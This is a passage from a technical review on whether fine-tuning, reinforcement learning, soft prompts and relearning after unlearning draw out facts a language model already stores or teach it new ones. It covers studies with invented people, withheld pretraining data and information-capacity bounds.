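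Gekhman and colleagues say they removed training facts that shared a subject or object with the test, but this deleted only 2.1% of the training data. For questions about which country something is in, 7,890 training facts and 996 test facts remained, so the two sets almost certainly still shared countries.

They also related accuracy to the facts the model had learned at each stage of training:

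$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of training facts, and *N*<sub>known</sub> and *N*<sub>unknown</sub> are the numbers of known and Unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce. On seven relations absent from the training data, the coefficient for known facts was 3.2 instead of 7.3. The model could not have learned those relations' class priors from their own facts, so the remaining benefit is better evidence of elicitation. The difference between the coefficients may come from learning what each trained question calls for or what its common answers are.

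*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes one way such teaching can spread, citing experiments in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model trained on several people born in Florence might then favor Florence as the birthplace of other people.

### Learning speed as evidence of storage

If models learn facts they already store faster than new ones, a tester might use learning speed to tell which facts a model had stored. The best support for this comes from facts nearly impossible to guess. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms that gives each term a numerical identifier, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia.

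Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, on 800 terms and their identifiers, each in five wordings. Before training, they sampled 50 answers per term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was right. The model's most probable answer was right for 2.8% of the terms before training and 71.9% after 20 passes. Most of that gain is teaching, since the model was tested on the facts it was trained on. It took an average of 2.9 passes to learn the terms it had latent knowledge of, compared with 11.4 for the rest.

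This head start follows from how training works. If a model gives the right answer a probability *p*, the log-odds have to rise by this amount before the answer is more likely than all others combined:

$$\text{distance} = \ln \frac{1-p}{p}$$

An answer that starts at 10% has to move by 2.2, and one that starts at one in a million by 13.8. The formula depends only on the starting probability, which a good guess can raise as much as a stored fact can. Suppose a model gives Florence a probability of 10% as Dante's birthplace because it has weakly stored the fact, and 10% as Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's because his name sounds Italian. Both answers have to move by 2.2, so learning speed alone would not show which fact the model had stored.

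A model is very unlikely to guess a seven-digit identifier by luck in 50 samples, so the early signal probably comes from pretraining. It may not for occupations or countries, though, because those are easier to guess.

Learning speed also depends on things other than latent knowledge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that, even after accounting for latent knowledge, the model learned identifiers faster if they were common in medical papers or if many diseases were linked to the term. These measures may reflect stored facts that 50 samples missed, or familiar strings of digits may be easier to learn. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) offers another reason why new facts are slow to learn. Models become overconfident in wrong answers as they acquire knowledge, and fine-tuning needs many steps to undo this. A model could then learn two equally unknown facts at different speeds because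 it is more confident in a wrong answer for one of them. Learning an answer such as "France" for one subject also makes it easier to learn for the next.

A tester could control for shared answers by shuffling the answers within a relation and training a second copy of the model on the false pairs. If the model learned the true pairs faster than the false ones, the difference would have to come from stored facts or name cues. A stricter design retrains a model on statistically independent facts, so that none helps to predict the rest.

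Testing the model on withheld facts is more direct than measuring how fast it learns. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on 400 identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and tested it on 400 others. Of the 379 it had got wrong at the start, 22 (5.8%) became right at some point during the 20 passes, almost all of them among the 40 or so with latent knowledge. The training pairs contain little information about other terms' identifiers, so this looks like elicitation. The effect is small, though, and some of it may be chance variation between passes, because a term counted even if its identifier was right only once. Of the 43 identifiers the model had got right before training, 24 went wrong at least once.

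### Reinforcement learning for recall

In the studies above, fine-tuning shows the model the right answer. Reinforcement learning instead has the model produce several answers to each training question, then makes the ones graded correct more probable and the others less probable. Teaching the model a new fact this way is harder because the method reinforces only answers the model produces itself, but it can still teach the model which answers tend to be right.

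In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, which had to answer without reasoning first. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 questions left it at 29.5%. The average relative gain across models and datasets was about 27%. The method made little difference on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions that the models rarely got right.

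Yang and colleagues argue that the training made stored facts easier to reach. After training, one or two sampled answers were as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 samples had been before. With 256 samples, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. The training also corrected about 52% of the errors where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, but only 6–13% of those where it had never appeared. These results fit a model that had stored the answers weakly, but they also fit one that had been guessing among a few dozen plausible answers and learned to guess better.

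The study only partly rules out teaching. Yang and colleagues removed test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question, but deliberately kept those that merely shared an answer. Lewis and colleagues had found that such questions are easier than questions with new answers. Two results suggest that shared answers were not the main cause of the gains on Natural Questions. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same answers but gained much less, and most gains carried over when the training and test questions came from different datasets.

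The case is weaker for PopQA, whose questions come from a small number of Wikidata relations. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 17.0% to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 22.3%. Since the two methods worked about equally well, learned answer patterns are a plausible explanation for both gains.

Some of the improvement may also come from the grading. Yang and colleagues graded answers with another model and had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The model accepted 45 answers from before training and 59 from after, a gain of 14, while the people accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. The samples are small, but they suggest that training also made the grading model less likely to reject right answers.

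Answer format had a larger effect in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026). Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. Its score rose by 27.1 points when the answer had to match the reference exactly, but by 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%, when the reference only had to appear in the extracted answer. About 17 points of the larger gain therefore came from writing the answer in the expected form.

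By the looser measure, the same model gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. These smaller gains are better evidence of elicitation than the 9.9 points on TriviaQA, which may partly reflect repeated questions. Ma and Hewitt report no filter for repeats, and Lewis and colleagues found near-duplicates in the training set for a third of the TriviaQA test questions they checked.

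## Experiments with planted, withheld and suppressed facts

Studies that fine-tune a model on natural facts rarely establish what the model had stored beforehand, and their training facts usually share answers or name cues with the test facts. Experimenters can avoid both problems by controlling what the model learns. They can plant invented facts with random answers, keep chosen facts out of the pretraining text, or suppress stored facts and try to recover them. A model trained on ordinary text without the test facts is also a better control than a random network, because it has learned language and should be about as easy to teach as the model under test.

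### Invented people with random attributes

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. A program picked each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random. Each biography also gave the city where the person worked, which was determined by the employer. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

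Assigning attributes at random removes the usual ways to guess them. Surnames are unrelated to birthplaces, and all 200 birth cities are equally likely, so someone who knew the birthplaces of half the people would guess only about 0.5% of the others correctly. Work cities are easier to guess, because 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York.

After pretraining on everyone's biography, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked the same questions about the other half. Accuracy depended on how varied the biographies had been:

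| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on the other half (%) |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences always in the same order | 9.7 |
| Five per person, reworded, same order | 41 |
| Five per person, same wording, sentences shuffled | 70 |
| Five per person, reworded and shuffled | 96.6 |

Nearly all of the 96.6% must come from elicitation, because the fine-tuning questions showed the model how to answer but contained no information about the people in the test.

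### Facts that are stored but hard to extract

The model had learned the single biographies despite the 9.7%. When it read one from the beginning, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning it correctly answered only a third of the questions about birth dates, which always came right after the name in the biographies, and did poorly on questions about the other attributes. A larger model, more pretraining and many fine-tuning settings didn't solve the problem.

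To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's internal vectors at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the employer classifier's accuracy was about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right from the person's name onward.

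The model trained on single biographies had apparently tied the employer to the sentences before it. In effect, it had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta, and a question that gives only a name supplies none of those details. The model would probably reach the right employer if it recited the whole biography, so the information was in the weights even though fine-tuning could not get the model to answer questions with it. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Calderon and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 show a milder version of this gap between storing a fact and being able to recall it.

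Allen-Zhu and Li also found ways to make the facts in single biographies extractable. Mixing the questions about half of the people into pretraining raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%. They also tried adding biographies of another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", each described in five varied versions. With fine-tuning only on questions about the celebrities, accuracy on the people with single biographies rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect. Since the web describes many people in many different ways, a model trained on it may store facts about rarely mentioned people in a more accessible form than the 9.7% suggests.

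A model trained to fill in blanks, as BERT is, did well on birth dates and majors but struggled with answers such as "Bellevue, WA". Allen-Zhu and Li explain that such a model can learn to predict "Bellevue" from the neighbouring "WA" without connecting it to the person. BERT may have stored some real birthplaces poorly for the same reason, since "Florence" often appears next to "Italy".

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) also found that, for natural facts, recall is not the best guide to what fine-tuning can use. They took relations that models already knew, such as the continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. For example, if "crab" stands for Europe, the model is trained on a fictional sentence saying that the emblem of Italy shows a crab, but it isn't told the rule. They then tested whether the model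 also gives "crab" for Munich, which was not in the training data.

Across 70 relations and eleven open models of 2 to 27 billion weights, success correlated strongly with how well a linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's vectors before fine-tuning. The correlation within each model was 0.87 to 0.92, and 0.70 to 0.82 after adjusting for how well the model recalled the relation, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text.

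The model cannot have stored the new labels, so fine-tuning has to teach them. But the model needs something it already associates with Munich to choose the right label for it. That could be a stored fact or a cue in the name. If a classifier can predict someone's nationality from how their surname sounds, fine-tuning can probably use the same cue.

### Retraining on independent facts

Random attributes make guessing easy to rule out, but testers usually want to know about facts a model learned from real text. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) started with facts that Llama 3 8B could answer questions about and suppressed them by unlearning. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen information while keeping its other abilities. Deeb and Roger wanted to know whether it had removed the facts or only made them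 harder to access.

Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. For a question whose answer is *Y*, a model with weights θ and an unlearning method *U*, this means that

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Here *I* is mutual information, so the equation means that the weights after unlearning contain no information about the answer. Nobody can check this directly for a large network, so Deeb and Roger divided the suppressed facts at random into a retraining set, *T*, and a test set, *V*. They retrained the model on *T* and measured whether its accuracy on *V* recovered. If unlearning had only suppressed the answers, retraining on *T* might undo the suppression for *V* too.

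Each dataset had five parts of 157 multiple-choice questions, four for retraining and one for testing. One dataset asked for the years of major events in the 20th century, such as when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978). Knowing the rough period helps little because the options are so close together, and knowing the date of an unrelated event, such as Pac-Man's release in 1980, helps little too. Another dataset used exam questions, with retraining and test questions from different groups of subjects. The third covered hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. To reduce overlap in this dataset, Deeb and Roger removed questions that were too similar or tested a skill, which cut it from 3,260 questions to 785.

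They measured recovery against the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three datasets and all three unlearning methods, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Most of the information therefore remained in the model after unlearning.

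The ratio makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it was, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one recovered to 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from chance from both scores lowers it to about 83% (45.4 of 55 points). A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 31% without that correction.

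### The independence condition

Recovery on *V* counts as elicitation only if the same retraining would not help a model that had never seen either set. For such a model, written *M*<sub>0</sub>, the condition is

$$\text{accuracy}_V(M_0 \text{ after training on } T) \approx \text{accuracy}_V(M_0)$$

If training on *T* raises the accuracy of *M*<sub>0</sub>, then *T* contains information about *V*, and some of the recovery may be teaching. Requiring that there be no such rise is stricter than requiring that *T* and *V* share no facts. The LAMA test facts don't overlap with their usual training facts, but Zhong and colleagues showed with random networks that they fail the stricter requirement.

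Deeb and Roger tested the condition on birth years they had assigned at random to generated names. Llama 3 had never seen these pairs. After training on *T*, it reached a best accuracy of 31.2% on *V*, which is about ten more right answers out of 157 than guessing would give. Because this is the highest score they obtained and not an average, luck could account for much of the excess.

This check was not possible for the event years, because Llama 3 had learned about those events in pretraining and there was no otherwise identical model that had not. The case for independence there rests on the content of the questions. A tester could test for one remaining source of teaching by retraining on the lists of options without naming the events. If accuracy rose on other lists, the options themselves would contain clues to the answers, for example because the right year tended to fall in the middle.

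Deeb and Roger also tested their method on facts they had hidden themselves. They taught Llama 3 the random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, while accuracy on other random birthdays stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. Unlearning had not changed the first half of the layers, so the information was still there for retraining to recover.

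However, the method can't prove that a fact is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, training on *T* might not help the model recall the facts in *V*, even if they were still stored.

### Withholding facts from pretraining

The most direct way to get a model that never saw the test facts is to train one. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released pairs of open models in two sizes, with 1 and 8 billion weights. They trained both models in a pair on the same web text, but for one of them they also inserted passages, including biographies and test questions. They randomized how often each passage appeared, from 0 to 256 times, and removed matching documents from the web text.

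A tester could tune the same kind of prompt on the models with and without the insertions. Any right answers from the model without them would show how much can be guessed or taught. This comparison is necessary because Wei and colleagues chose the names in the biographies to fit each person's nationality, so a model that had never read a biography could still guess the nationality from the name. It could not guess the random identification code that each biography also contains.

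Removing natural facts is harder, because a model can learn a fact from text that never states it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) studied facts that OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, first learned during a particular stretch of pretraining. They returned to the checkpoint before that stretch, replaced selected documents and repeated that part of the training.

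When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above what always choosing the most common answer would achieve. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either one, which changed 17–44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely moved. They suggest that the model may have combined information from several documents or relied on text from earlier in training, which they had not changed.

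Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed 500 facts from Persian text, then continued training an English model with 572 million weights on that text. They then asked the model in Persian to choose the right object from five candidates. In the hard version, the wrong candidates were similar to the right one. If the question was about an Iranian's birthplace, the wrong candidates were other Iranian cities, so a Persian-sounding name was little help. In the easy version, the wrong candidates were random answers from the same relation.

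| Persian text used in training | Text removed (%) | Hard candidates (%) | Random candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Full text | 0 | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 0.6 | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 8.5 | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Without random sentences on other topics | 7.8 | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Training on the full text raised accuracy on the hard candidates by 20.6 points over the English-only model. Removing the sentences that named both subject and object cut this gain by only about a third. Oji and colleagues think the model also learned from passages that spread a fact over several sentences. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text had almost no effect, so the loss came from the missing facts rather than the smaller amount of text.

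Even with every mention of the subject removed, the model did better than the English-only one. It got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 24.4% of those it did not know in English. This suggests that some knowledge carried over from English, which would be elicitation across languages. The random candidates raised the score by another 10 points, but the English-only model also did better on them, so part of that increase comes from guessing.

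### Documents published after pretraining

An easier way to find facts a model has not seen is to use new documents. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after OLMo 2's training data cutoff, and used a search tool to confirm that the data did not contain them. They wrote 6,435 fill-in questions about stated facts and 430 that required an inference, and turned many of them into multiple-choice questions.

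Before reading any of the documents, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 34.3% of the factual multiple-choice questions and 41.3% of the inference questions correctly. Evidently, a model can use general knowledge and the plausibility of the wording to rule out some options, even if it has never seen the document. After training that closely followed the original pretraining, factual accuracy rose to between 37.2% and 42.3%, depending on how the new material was written. The documents therefore added up to 8 points, and judging by the 42.3% alone would greatly overstate their effect.

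In this test, training on the original documents alone brought factual accuracy to 37.2%, and adding nine paraphrases of each raised it to 37.5%. Training only on blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the same material brought it to 42.3%. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases help mainly when each training step uses a small batch of text, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's rewriting experiment. With larger batches, the general text in each batch already keeps the model from overfitting to one wording, so paraphrases add little.

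### Planted facts and natural ones

Facts planted by fine-tuning may also respond differently to unlearning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned Llama 3 on the random birthdays and then applied the same three unlearning methods as before. For two of the methods, recovery was below 35%, close to chance. For natural facts, recovery with those two methods had been at least 88%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments with planted facts will underestimate how much of a model's natural knowledge survives unlearning.

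This comparison rests on one planted dataset, and a small flaw in an earlier version of that dataset reversed the result. A few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, retraining mostly did not recover it.

Other planted facts have been easier to bring back. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They made the model unlearn ten of the authors, then tested whether it could give an author's full name from details such as place and date of birth. Retraining on the same kind of question about other authors restored names more effectively than retraining on different questions about the forgotten authors, even though the latter contained the forgotten names, sometimes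 next to the birthplaces. With one unlearning method, retraining on the questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, while a few updates on the similarly worded questions about other authors brought names back.

The similarly worded questions contained none of the missing names, so their effect looks like elicitation. This effect also shows that a failed recovery may only mean that the tester retrained on the wrong form of question. But in Deeb and Roger's birthday test, the retraining and test questions had the same form, so wording does not explain the difference between the two studies.

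### Facts that predict one another

Real facts seldom meet the independence condition. A person's birthplace is a good clue to a sibling's, and the year a war ended narrows down the year of the peace treaty. Even for Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, the employer determines the work city.

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, allow for such links by measuring them. They worked with knowledge-graph embeddings, which are models that store a vector for each person, place or relation and use these vectors to rank possible facts. They took one model that had unlearned a set of facts and another that had trained from scratch without them, and gave both the same further training on other facts. The second model also began to rank the missing facts higher, because it could infer some of them from what remained. Fazel and colleagues therefore count only the difference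 between the two gains:

$$\text{leakage} = \left(A^{\text{after}}_{\text{unlearned}} - A^{\text{before}}_{\text{unlearned}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{after}}_{\text{never saw}} - A^{\text{before}}_{\text{never saw}}\right)$$

Here *A* measures how highly a model ranks the missing facts. If further training raised *A* by 30 points in the unlearned model and by 10 in the model that was never trained on the facts, the leakage would be 20 points. In one test, an existing unlearning method leaked about as much as it had removed.

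With the same subtraction, a tester could use related facts to probe a language model if there were a matching model trained without the test facts. Hubble provides such pairs with up to 8 billion weights. For larger models, Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining, so testers of those models still have to look for facts that barely predict one another.

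## How much information a prompt or a weight update can supply

For most large models, no matching model without the test facts exists. Counting the facts a prompt has room for is a weak way to rule out teaching, because a prompt can produce many right answers with very little information and without holding any separate facts. If a prompt with room for only a few facts adds hundreds of right answers, the rest did not necessarily come from the model.

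### What it takes to name one answer

One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of *N* options takes log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. For the roughly 21,000 tokens in LAMA's shared vocabulary, this comes to

$$\log_2 21{,}000 \approx 14.4 \text{ bits}$$

A prompt that used 14 bits to make a model always answer "Antarctica" would get 72% of LAMA's continent facts right. Naming the most common answer in the training data for each of LAMA's 41 relations takes about 590 bits and scores 17.3% overall.

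Unrelated facts take far more information. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of their invented people one of 200 equally likely birth cities, so each birthplace takes 7.6 bits and a thousand take about 7,600. An AutoPrompt query consists of five tokens from BERT's vocabulary of about 29,000, so it can supply at most 75 bits, enough for nine of those birthplaces. But 75 bits is five times what it takes to name a common answer, and AutoPrompt's query for offices held made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone.

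A prompt or weight update that can supply only a little information therefore can't encode a long list of separate facts, but it could still encode a class prior. A tuned prompt would gain little from such a list anyway when the training and test facts don't overlap.

### What a soft prompt can hold

OptiPrompt tunes 3,840 numbers per relation. At 32 bits each, they could in principle hold about 123,000 bits, but a model can use only a small part of that.

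Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a frozen model can recover from one tuned vector. They put the vector in front of a text and adjusted it until the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. They also calculated how many bits the vector saved:

$$\text{gain} = H_{\text{without vector}} - H_{\text{with vector}}$$

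*H* is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one that it predicts with certainty costs nothing. The results for three of the models were:

| Model | Longest book passage (tokens) | Gain (bits) | Longest random text (tokens) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 396 | 65 | 501 |
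| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

The random texts were made of words drawn at random from a dictionary. No model could have stored these texts, so the vector supplied everything specific to them. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama 3.2 1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

Each of these vectors had to produce only one text, whereas a prompt for place of birth has to work for many people. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, ran a test closer to the birthplace case. They tuned a prompt of 190 vectors to help a frozen model with 2.2 million weights predict 64 sequences of random tokens. The model had to identify each sequence from its opening tokens before continuing it, much as a model has to identify a person before giving a birthplace. The prompt stored only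 0.19 bits per tuned number, compared with about one bit for Kuratov and colleagues' vectors in Llama 3.2 1B. Tan and colleagues ran this test only once.

At 0.19 bits per number, OptiPrompt's five vectors would hold about 730 bits. At the rate for Pythia-160M, the model closest in size to BERT-base, they would hold 2,000 to 2,500 bits. Neither study tested BERT, so both estimates are rough. They suggest that OptiPrompt could not hold a list of its 800 training answers, which would take about 11,500 bits at 14.4 bits each. But even the lower estimate is about 50 times the 14.4 bits needed to specify the most common answer.

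A vector also carried about ten times as many bits in Llama 3.1 8B as in Pythia-160M. If tuning helps a larger model more, that may be because the same number of vectors can teach it more.

### What a prompt can change inside the network

Capacity is not the only limit on a prompt. In a transformer's attention layers, each position gathers information from other positions and gives some more weight than others. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out how a tuned vector in front of the query affects one such layer. If the output at some position was **t** before, it becomes

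$$\mathbf{t}' = \alpha\, W\mathbf{s} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathbf{t}$$

Here **s** is the tuned vector, *W* is a fixed matrix in the network, and α is the share of attention that the vector receives. The vector shifts every output toward the same point, *W***s**, and the query affects only the strength of the shift. The layer divides the rest of its attention among the query's words in the same proportions as it would without the vector.

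Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it descending order with 85% accuracy, while a tuned prefix scored 0%. Another model had learned four tasks, but its input didn't specify which one to perform. A prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix combined two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix scored only 1% on counting how often each number occurred, which pretraining had not covered. They conclude that prompts can elicit or combine what a model learned in pretraining but can't teach it a completely new task.

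This is less reassuring for factual probes, because a class prior doesn't require a new task. Suppose the prompt adds the same vector **b** to the network's final vector **v** for every subject. The score of an object *o*, whose token has the vector **e**<sub>o</sub>, is then

$$\text{score}(o) = \mathbf{e}_o \cdot \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{e}_o \cdot \mathbf{b}$$

The second term does not depend on the query's subject. If it is large enough for "Antarctica", the model will always answer "Antarctica".

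Li and colleagues used a tuned prompt to teach a pretrained GPT-2 random word tags, which a constant shift couldn't do because it can't produce different tags for different words. Petrov and colleagues' result for one layer therefore doesn't rule out teaching in a deep network, and they also show that a prefix can alter attention in the next layer. In BERT, the prompt's positions also take in information from the subject, so from the second layer on, what they add can differ from one subject to the next.

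Other results show how much a prompt can do in principle. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that, given the right prompt, can approximate any function from a broad class. Petrov and colleagues constructed one in which a single vector works as a lookup table with one entry for each possible input. They add that real models don't work this way, because nobody trains them to read such tables.

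Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that the network doesn't need a special design. A single attention layer with random weights is enough if the prompt contains one suitable vector for each known data point. For a new input *x*, the network then averages the known answers *y<sub>i</sub>*, giving more weight to inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* close to *x*:

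$$\hat{f}(x) \approx \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

*K* is a weight that shrinks with distance. This method is purely teaching, since the network has stored nothing and the prompt holds all the data. It works when similar inputs have similar answers. Birthplaces mostly don't fit that pattern, but similar names sometimes point to the same country, so a prompt of this kind could teach name cues.

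Hsu and Lai calculated their vectors by solving equations, and ordinary tuning might never find them. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) makes the same point about an earlier proof for prefixes. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) find that a soft prompt can make a model trained on coin flips predict like one particular coin, but that only changing the weights can make it predict like an even mixture of two.

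### What a weight update can hold

A weight update can supply far more information than a prompt. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their small model, it stored 3.95 bits per weight. LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small added matrices, stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight. Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight.

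At 3.95 bits per weight, BERT-base could store over 430 million bits. The training answers for BERTriple, the fine-tuned BERT, contain at most 590,000 bits (41,000 answers at 14.4 bits each), so counting bits can't rule out any kind of teaching by fine-tuning. A network also doesn't need pretraining to store information. Once Tan and colleagues let training adjust the overall scale of the outputs, LoRA stored 3.23 bits per trained parameter on a random network and 2.96 on a pretrained one.

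They also measured how much a model stores about individual facts. They planted random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits, among the training answers and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for three passes. The model stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. So even a short training run can put much of an unguessable fact into the weights if the training set repeats it.

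Reinforcement learning stored none of the identifiers, because the model never produced them. This makes it a safer way to elicit rare facts. However, it can still teach a class prior, because a model that already answers "Antarctica" occasionally will be rewarded for it.

### Excess description length

Capacity only limits what a model could learn from training. To measure what it does learn, Donoway and colleagues define excess description length (EDL), which uses the same encoding costs as Kuratov and colleagues' gain. During the first pass through *n* training examples, the tester records what each answer costs just before the model trains on it. After training, the tester measures the average cost of new answers and subtracts *n* times that average:

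$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss on answer *y<sub>i</sub>* to question *x<sub>i</sub>*, θ<sub>i−1</sub> is the model just before it trains on that example, θ* is the final model, and *L*<sub>test</sub> is its average loss per new answer.

Donoway and colleagues explain the sum with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical models and the same questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using the model's current predictions to shorten each message, and both train their models on each answer before she sends the next. The sum is the total number of bits she sends. The second term is the number of bits she would need to send the same number of new answers after training. The difference is the information from training that helps with new questions.

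For four examples, with invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Example | Probability of the right answer before training on it | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Encoding the four answers takes 8 bits in total. If new answers take an average of 0.5 bits each after training, EDL is 8 − 4 × 0.5 = 6 bits, or 1.5 bits per example. The result depends on the training procedure. For example, slower learning increases the bits needed for the early answers, so comparisons should use the same training settings.

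Donoway and colleagues use simple models of learning to show what EDL measures. In one, each answer is drawn at random from ten equally likely options, so it takes 3.3 bits to encode in both training and testing. EDL is therefore zero even if the model memorizes the whole training set. The same would happen with birthplaces assigned at random to people the model has never encountered, because memorizing half of them wouldn't reduce the bits needed to encode the other half. EDL thus doesn't measure the teaching of unrelated facts. On a probe of such facts, it can reflect only elicitation or patterns such as class priors and name cues, and the tester needs to distinguish elicitation from those patterns.

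In another of the models, a single example settles which rule applies. Suppose a model has stored people's places of birth and death but has no information about which the tester wants. For Dante, it gives Florence and Ravenna a probability of one half each. The example "Dante, Florence" takes 1 bit to encode, and if it establishes that the tester wants birthplaces, every later birthplace the model has stored takes no bits. EDL is then only 1 bit, although accuracy may have doubled. Donoway and colleagues use this to explain why elicitation can need so little data.

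A third model covers the format of an answer. A model that has not yet learned the expected format has high loss on the first few examples and then improves quickly, which can make EDL per example drop temporarily before any real learning begins. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. In a cloze query, though, the answer is a single token, and the model can get the form of that token wrong, as when BERT filled in "Danish" instead of a country. The nearest equivalent would be to score only country names.

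From these models and their own experiments, Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation and teaching to differ in three ways:

| Measure | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the training set grows | Falls steadily | May rise first |
| Total EDL relative to the improvement | Small | Large |
| Bits per trained number beyond which small updates do worse than full fine-tuning | About 0.01–0.1 | More than 1 |

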